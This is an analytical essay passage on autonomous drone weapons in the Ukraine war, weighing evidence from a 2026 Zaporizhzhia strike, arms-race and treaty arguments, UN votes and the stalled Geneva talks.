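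Something similar had happened five years earlier with the war in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, among them the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It wrote that the autonomous drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in autonomous mode, or explain how it knew the mode was on. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. New Scientist and other outlets nevertheless ran headlines about a possible first autonomous attack on humans.

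Kokhanovskyy's account is stronger than the UN experts' in one respect, because he says outright that the crew used the autonomous mode on purpose, but unlike the experts, he had a product to sell.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had physical evidence in the next case. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, 24 August), Kramer (2026) reported that a Russian Molniya, a small drone resembling a model aeroplane, attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

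Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which the developers had trained it to recognise.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the module from the attack, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code that they said listed the kinds of objects the drone would attack.

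The missing antennas and radio silence suggest that nobody was piloting the drones, but a Shahed flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. The Nvidia module is also inconclusive. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a drone with the same module and a radio modem that let operators control it from up to 150 kilometres away. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Ukrainian intelligence found another Nvidia module in a Russian cruise missile.

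The code is the best evidence that the drone selected its own target, but the public has only the Ukrainian investigators' description of it. Reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but this verifies only the hardware, not the software. Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

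Even so, the case is much better documented than earlier Ukrainian claims. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on a post by a Ukrainian major general for the claim that a new Shahed could identify targets on its own. The general was also complaining about how slowly Ukraine bought new weapons.

People who accept the technical findings can disagree about what they mean. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

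Both descriptions are fair. The drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon, because its software was meant to select the object it would hit. But it was far less autonomous than the "Terminator" quadcopters supposedly were. People chose the petrol station and the type of object, and the software only had to pick which tank to hit within a small area. People also decided to attack a place where civilians were likely to be.

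Bubynets and the two men died because the drone failed to steer around a building on its way to propane tanks. The software apparently did not choose to kill them, although a successful hit on the tanks might well have killed people too.

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. The claim does not cover the deaths of soldiers or attacks by other countries' drones. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another AI-generated entry, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". But by Kramer's account, the operators had selected the station, and the drone hit a wall.

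### How common such weapons are

Reporting from July and August 2026 suggests that drones that pick their own targets are still experimental on both sides. According to Meduza, armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator has picked it. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing self-targeting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the targets included petrol stations and military recruitment centres. It is not clear why Russia chose these targets.

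In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) interviewed Fedorov at the end of July, shortly after his dismissal as defence minister. Fedorov said that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. Three and a half years earlier, he had seen great potential for such drones in the next six months. He had strong reasons to promote the drone, since he had championed robotic warfare in office and named it among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

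Drones that attack other drones are a partial exception. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reported in June that Ukraine had brought down dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems and expected to bring down many more. Trusting software with this job is easier because a Shahed drone has nobody on board, though falling debris can still hurt people. But these interceptions are very few compared with the more than 800,000 targets that Fedorov said Ukrainian drones had hit in less than six months.

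There may have been more autonomous attacks than anyone has reported, since a drone with no link to its operator sends back no video. But Ukrainian units have a practical reason to avoid such attacks. They earn ePoints by filming their hits, so a hit by a drone with no link earns its crew nothing unless another drone records it.

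## How the war is used to argue for and against autonomous weapons

Few drones in Ukraine choose their own targets, but people already cite the war as a reason to build weapons that do and as a reason to ban them. Both sides tend to agree that the war shows how future wars will be fought.

### The arms-race argument

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the war in Ukraine shows how future wars will be fought, that rivals such as Russia and China are learning from it, and that a state that holds back will lose. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* makes a version of this case while also supporting strong legal safeguards. It describes Ukraine as a "real-time laboratory" for AI in war and calls an outright ban on military AI "neither realistic nor strategic", arguing that Russia is unlikely to pause and that democracies that hold back risk falling behind.

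People who make this argument also assume, usually without saying so, that the lesson of Ukraine is that armies need autonomous weapons. The lesson could instead be that armies need a great many cheap drones flown by human pilots.

The United States has used Ukraine's experience with other technology to argue for autonomous systems. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Hicks cited Starlink satellites, Switchblade drones and commercial satellite images in Ukraine as evidence that commercial technology could be decisive against an invader. None of these is an autonomous weapon. Systems bought through Replicator also remained subject to Pentagon policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment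 over the use of force". By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds of systems rather than thousands.

In a memorandum of 10 July 2025, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, defence secretary Pete Hegseth called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and noted that they had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. He let field commanders buy small drones themselves, told the armed forces to treat them as consumables, like ammunition, and wanted every squad to have cheap attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. The casualty figures are a good reason to buy small drones but not to let software choose targets, because people chose the targets in nearly all of those attacks.

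Defence-technology executives have more openly used the war to argue for autonomous weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote an essay in the Wall Street Journal in July 2023 headlined "The Future of War Has Come in Ukraine: Drone Swarms". Two years later his company Swift Beat agreed to make hundreds of thousands of drones for Ukraine. Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, argues that smarter weapons are also more ethical, since a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. But in Ukraine the usual alternative to an autonomous drone is a drone with a pilot, who can tell them apart. The Pentagon chose Anduril drones for Replicator. Schmidt and Luckey may be right about the future of war, but both stand to make a lot of money if governments believe them.

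### Do Ukraine's lessons apply elsewhere?

Some researchers doubted that drones were transforming war even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Beware the Hype*, a 2021 study by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, compared the wars in Syria, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine's Donbas region. It concluded that none of the four was "game changing". Drones had mostly taken over jobs that crewed aircraft already did, and they worked well only as part of a larger system of sensors, jammers, air defences and commanders.

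The study gives two reasons for caution that still apply. First, armies publish video from their drones, which makes drones look more important than things a camera cannot show, such as electronic warfare. Borchert and colleagues called this "warstreaming" and speculated that it might eventually change how armies fight. Ukraine's ePoints scheme, which rewards units for filmed hits, is close to what they had in mind. Second, some features of a war depend on who is fighting it. Russia could send threatening text messages to the families of Ukrainian soldiers partly because a Russian company owned a Ukrainian mobile network, an advantage few other attackers will have.

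The study proved a poor guide to what drones were about to do, though. Within four years they were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, and an analyst who took the study as a reason to ignore small drones would have made a serious mistake.

In *Is Ukraine the future of war?* (2026), Taras Fedirko, an anthropologist at the University of Glasgow, accepts that drones dominate the front but thinks politicians have misunderstood why. He interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and support staff, who described drones as a way to cope with too few people and too few shells. Ukraine's arms industry collapsed in the 1990s, poverty shrank its population, and Western partners delivered ammunition unreliably. A £200 consumer drone with a grenade attached, which Fedirko calls an "austerity technology", could temporarily make up for some of the shortages.

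Fedirko criticizes British policy. In the preface to the UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that the battlefields of Ukraine were transforming "the very nature of warfare" and that Britain must adapt. Fedirko suspects that drones appeal to Britain partly because its army has missed its recruitment targets almost every year for more than a decade. He also points out that Ukraine invites foreign arms makers to "co-create the future of warfare", which means its government is trying to bring about the future it predicts.

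Fedirko's explanation is convincing for Ukraine, but it undermines the first premise less than he suggests. Many rich countries also have small armies and few shells, so they may well adopt drones for the same reason. Russia has far more people and a much larger arms industry than Ukraine, yet it turned to drones too. Scarcity probably explains why Ukraine moved first and relied on drones so heavily, but not why both armies kept using them.

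Geography is a stronger reason to doubt that lessons from Ukraine apply to a war over Taiwan. Most FPV drones fly a few tens of kilometres at best, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A war there would be fought largely with ships, aircraft and long-range missiles, so it could not look much like the kill zone in the Donbas. It could still favour autonomy, because links to distant drones over the sea would be hard to protect from jamming. But planners would have to establish that from conditions in the Pacific rather than from casualty figures in Pokrovsk.

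### The regulation argument

Supporters of a treaty also believe that Ukraine shows where war is heading, and they think states must act now because of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case in *Nature* in February 2023, in an article subtitled "Russia's war in Ukraine shows why the world must enact a ban". He argued that the conflict was pushing the world towards weapons that find and kill people without supervision. Nobody had documented such a weapon in Ukraine at the time, so he was arguing from the trend. Russell's larger fear is scale, because a thousand piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, while one person could launch a thousand or even a million autonomous ones.

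Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history. He predicted that drones would soon attack people with no human involved, and said that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same speech, he announced that Ukraine would open up its arms exports and recommended its weapons as tested in a real war.

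The arms-race argument can be sound advice for one country acting alone even if the regulation argument is sound advice for all countries together. Suppose two countries would both prefer that neither had autonomous weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. Until they have an agreement they trust, each has reason both to build the weapons and to want the agreement.

In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating on a battlefield within a few years. She worries that if no agreement is reached, the incentives to use them will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians.

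The most precise proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which since 2021 has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and duration of use, and generally only where no civilians are present. Ukraine's interceptor drones could probably satisfy these rules, but the "Terminator" quadcopters could not if they worked as described. The ban on targeting people might not cover the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, because it was supposed to attack propane tanks, but the limit on use near civilians would.

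*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, again called for a legally binding instrument. It quotes a warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

Supporters of a treaty weaken their case when they treat every drone as autonomous. Deen (2026) wrote in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the growing use of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in Ukraine and other wars had triggered the call for a treaty. People fly most of those drones remotely. The call is also older than the full-scale war, since campaigners founded Stop Killer Robots in 2013 and governments began discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014.

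The most serious difficulty with a treaty is verification. An inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether its software needs a person's approval to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could judge this only from code in the wreckage. A treaty might still influence what armies buy, how they train and what their commanders dare to order. The laws of war already work largely this way, without inspections of every weapon. But this will not much reassure a government that expects its enemy to cheat.

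### Why Ukraine might refuse to go first

A country fighting for survival has a special reason to object to a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. If Ukraine accepts limits and Russia doesn't, Ukrainians are the ones who suffer. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, describes the view that ethical debate is a peacetime luxury. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told the Ukrainian outlet, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He also called the human in the loop an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the software.

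Ukraine's experience with landmines shows that it is reasonable for a country to fear being bound by a weapons ban before its enemy is. Ukraine joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did. In June 2025, with Russian mines covering large parts of Ukraine, Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from the treaty.

The objection is stronger against a one-sided ban than against regulation in general. No treaty would bind Ukraine unless it chose to join, and it could join on conditions. When states banned poison gas in war in 1925, many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. Even without a treaty, Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation, although UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons as such. The ministry could relax its rules much more easily than parliament could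 withdraw from a treaty.

### What governments did

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which governments want to move towards rules. The first two rows below come from the General Assembly's voting records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024), and the third comes from a UN press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

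| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Ukraine | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | Against | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | For or did not vote | Against | Against |

The press release lists only the countries that opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained. Ukraine is in neither group, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that support stayed at about the same level in 2026.

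Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania changed their votes as Ukraine did, supporting the resolution in 2023 and abstaining in 2024. A year later only Poland was still abstaining. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) points out that many of the countries that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. The countries most afraid of Russia may have become less willing to support rules. They may also have objected to the consultations that the 2024 resolution set up in New York, since some governments disliked having a second set of talks outside the established ones in Geneva. It is unclear from the votes which reason mattered to Ukraine.

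The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped that the review conference of November 2026 would start negotiations.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final morning, 21 November, delegates were considering a weaker text, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and ninety minutes later both were gone. The conference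 agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, puts the end of the talks just before 5am.

Løvold blames the weak result on both Russia and the United States, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes it to opposition from both. Løvold says the Americans helped whittle down the text during the week and Russia held out on the last night.

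Russia's conduct supports the arms-race argument in one respect, since a government that will not even negotiate limits is unlikely to observe them voluntarily. The American record fits the argument less well. Proponents say democracies build these weapons reluctantly and would stop if their rivals did, yet the United States voted against the 2025 resolution and then helped weaken the proposal for talks.

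### The war in writing on AI risk

Writers on the dangers of AI often cite Ukraine as proof that autonomous weapons have arrived, but they sometimes misdescribe the weapons. One 2025 survey lists the Lancet, the Switchblade and the Phoenix Ghost as AI-enabled drones and calls the last two Ukrainian, though both are American. AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, which US troops were using in Afghanistan a decade before the full-scale invasion. Aevex Aerospace makes the Phoenix Ghost, and the Pentagon announced the first 121 for Ukraine in April 2022.

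"AI-enabled" is misleading too. A Switchblade operator watches video from the drone, picks the target and can call off the attack. The Pentagon described the Phoenix Ghost as similar and said its operators needed some training. The label is easiest to defend for the Russian Lancet, whose maker has advertised automatic target recognition, but it too had a human operator. The survey could easily lead readers to think that both armies had used AI weapons from the start, when its examples are mostly remote-controlled munitions.

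Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. This does not require superhuman AI. The war in Ukraine cannot yet confirm the argument, however, because Russia has suffered very heavy casualties despite using enormous numbers of drones.

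Organisations concerned with AI risk also take part in the treaty debate. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, one such organisation, called the outcome of the Geneva conference an "empty agreement".

### Is it wrong to call Ukraine a laboratory?

The first ethical objection to calling Ukraine a "laboratory" is that people caught in the war have not consented to an experiment. Researchers must get permission from their human subjects and let them leave, but civilians under bombardment gave no permission and conscripts cannot leave. The word also encourages outsiders to see the war as useful. A company that needs combat data, or an army that wants to watch new weapons at work, gains something from each month of fighting.

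Ukrainian officials advertise their country as a laboratory. The journalist Antony Loewenstein uses the same word as an accusation in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), where he argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance tools on Palestinians and then sells them abroad as proven.

Defenders of testing weapons in Ukraine reply that the country chose to be a laboratory. Its ministers promoted the label, and its government set up Test in Ukraine. The war would be fought there whether or not anyone tested weapons, and a working prototype may save the soldiers who use it. These defenders consider it patronising to treat Ukrainians as victims of an arrangement that Ukraine itself proposed.

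That is a good answer to the charge that foreign companies are exploiting Ukraine against its will. It is a weaker answer for individuals, because a conscript who receives a prototype may have little say in a trial that a minister agreed to. It also covers only the tests that Ukraine runs, and Russia is testing weapons there too. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, the three people at the petrol station died in a trial of Russian targeting software that nobody in Ukraine had agreed to.
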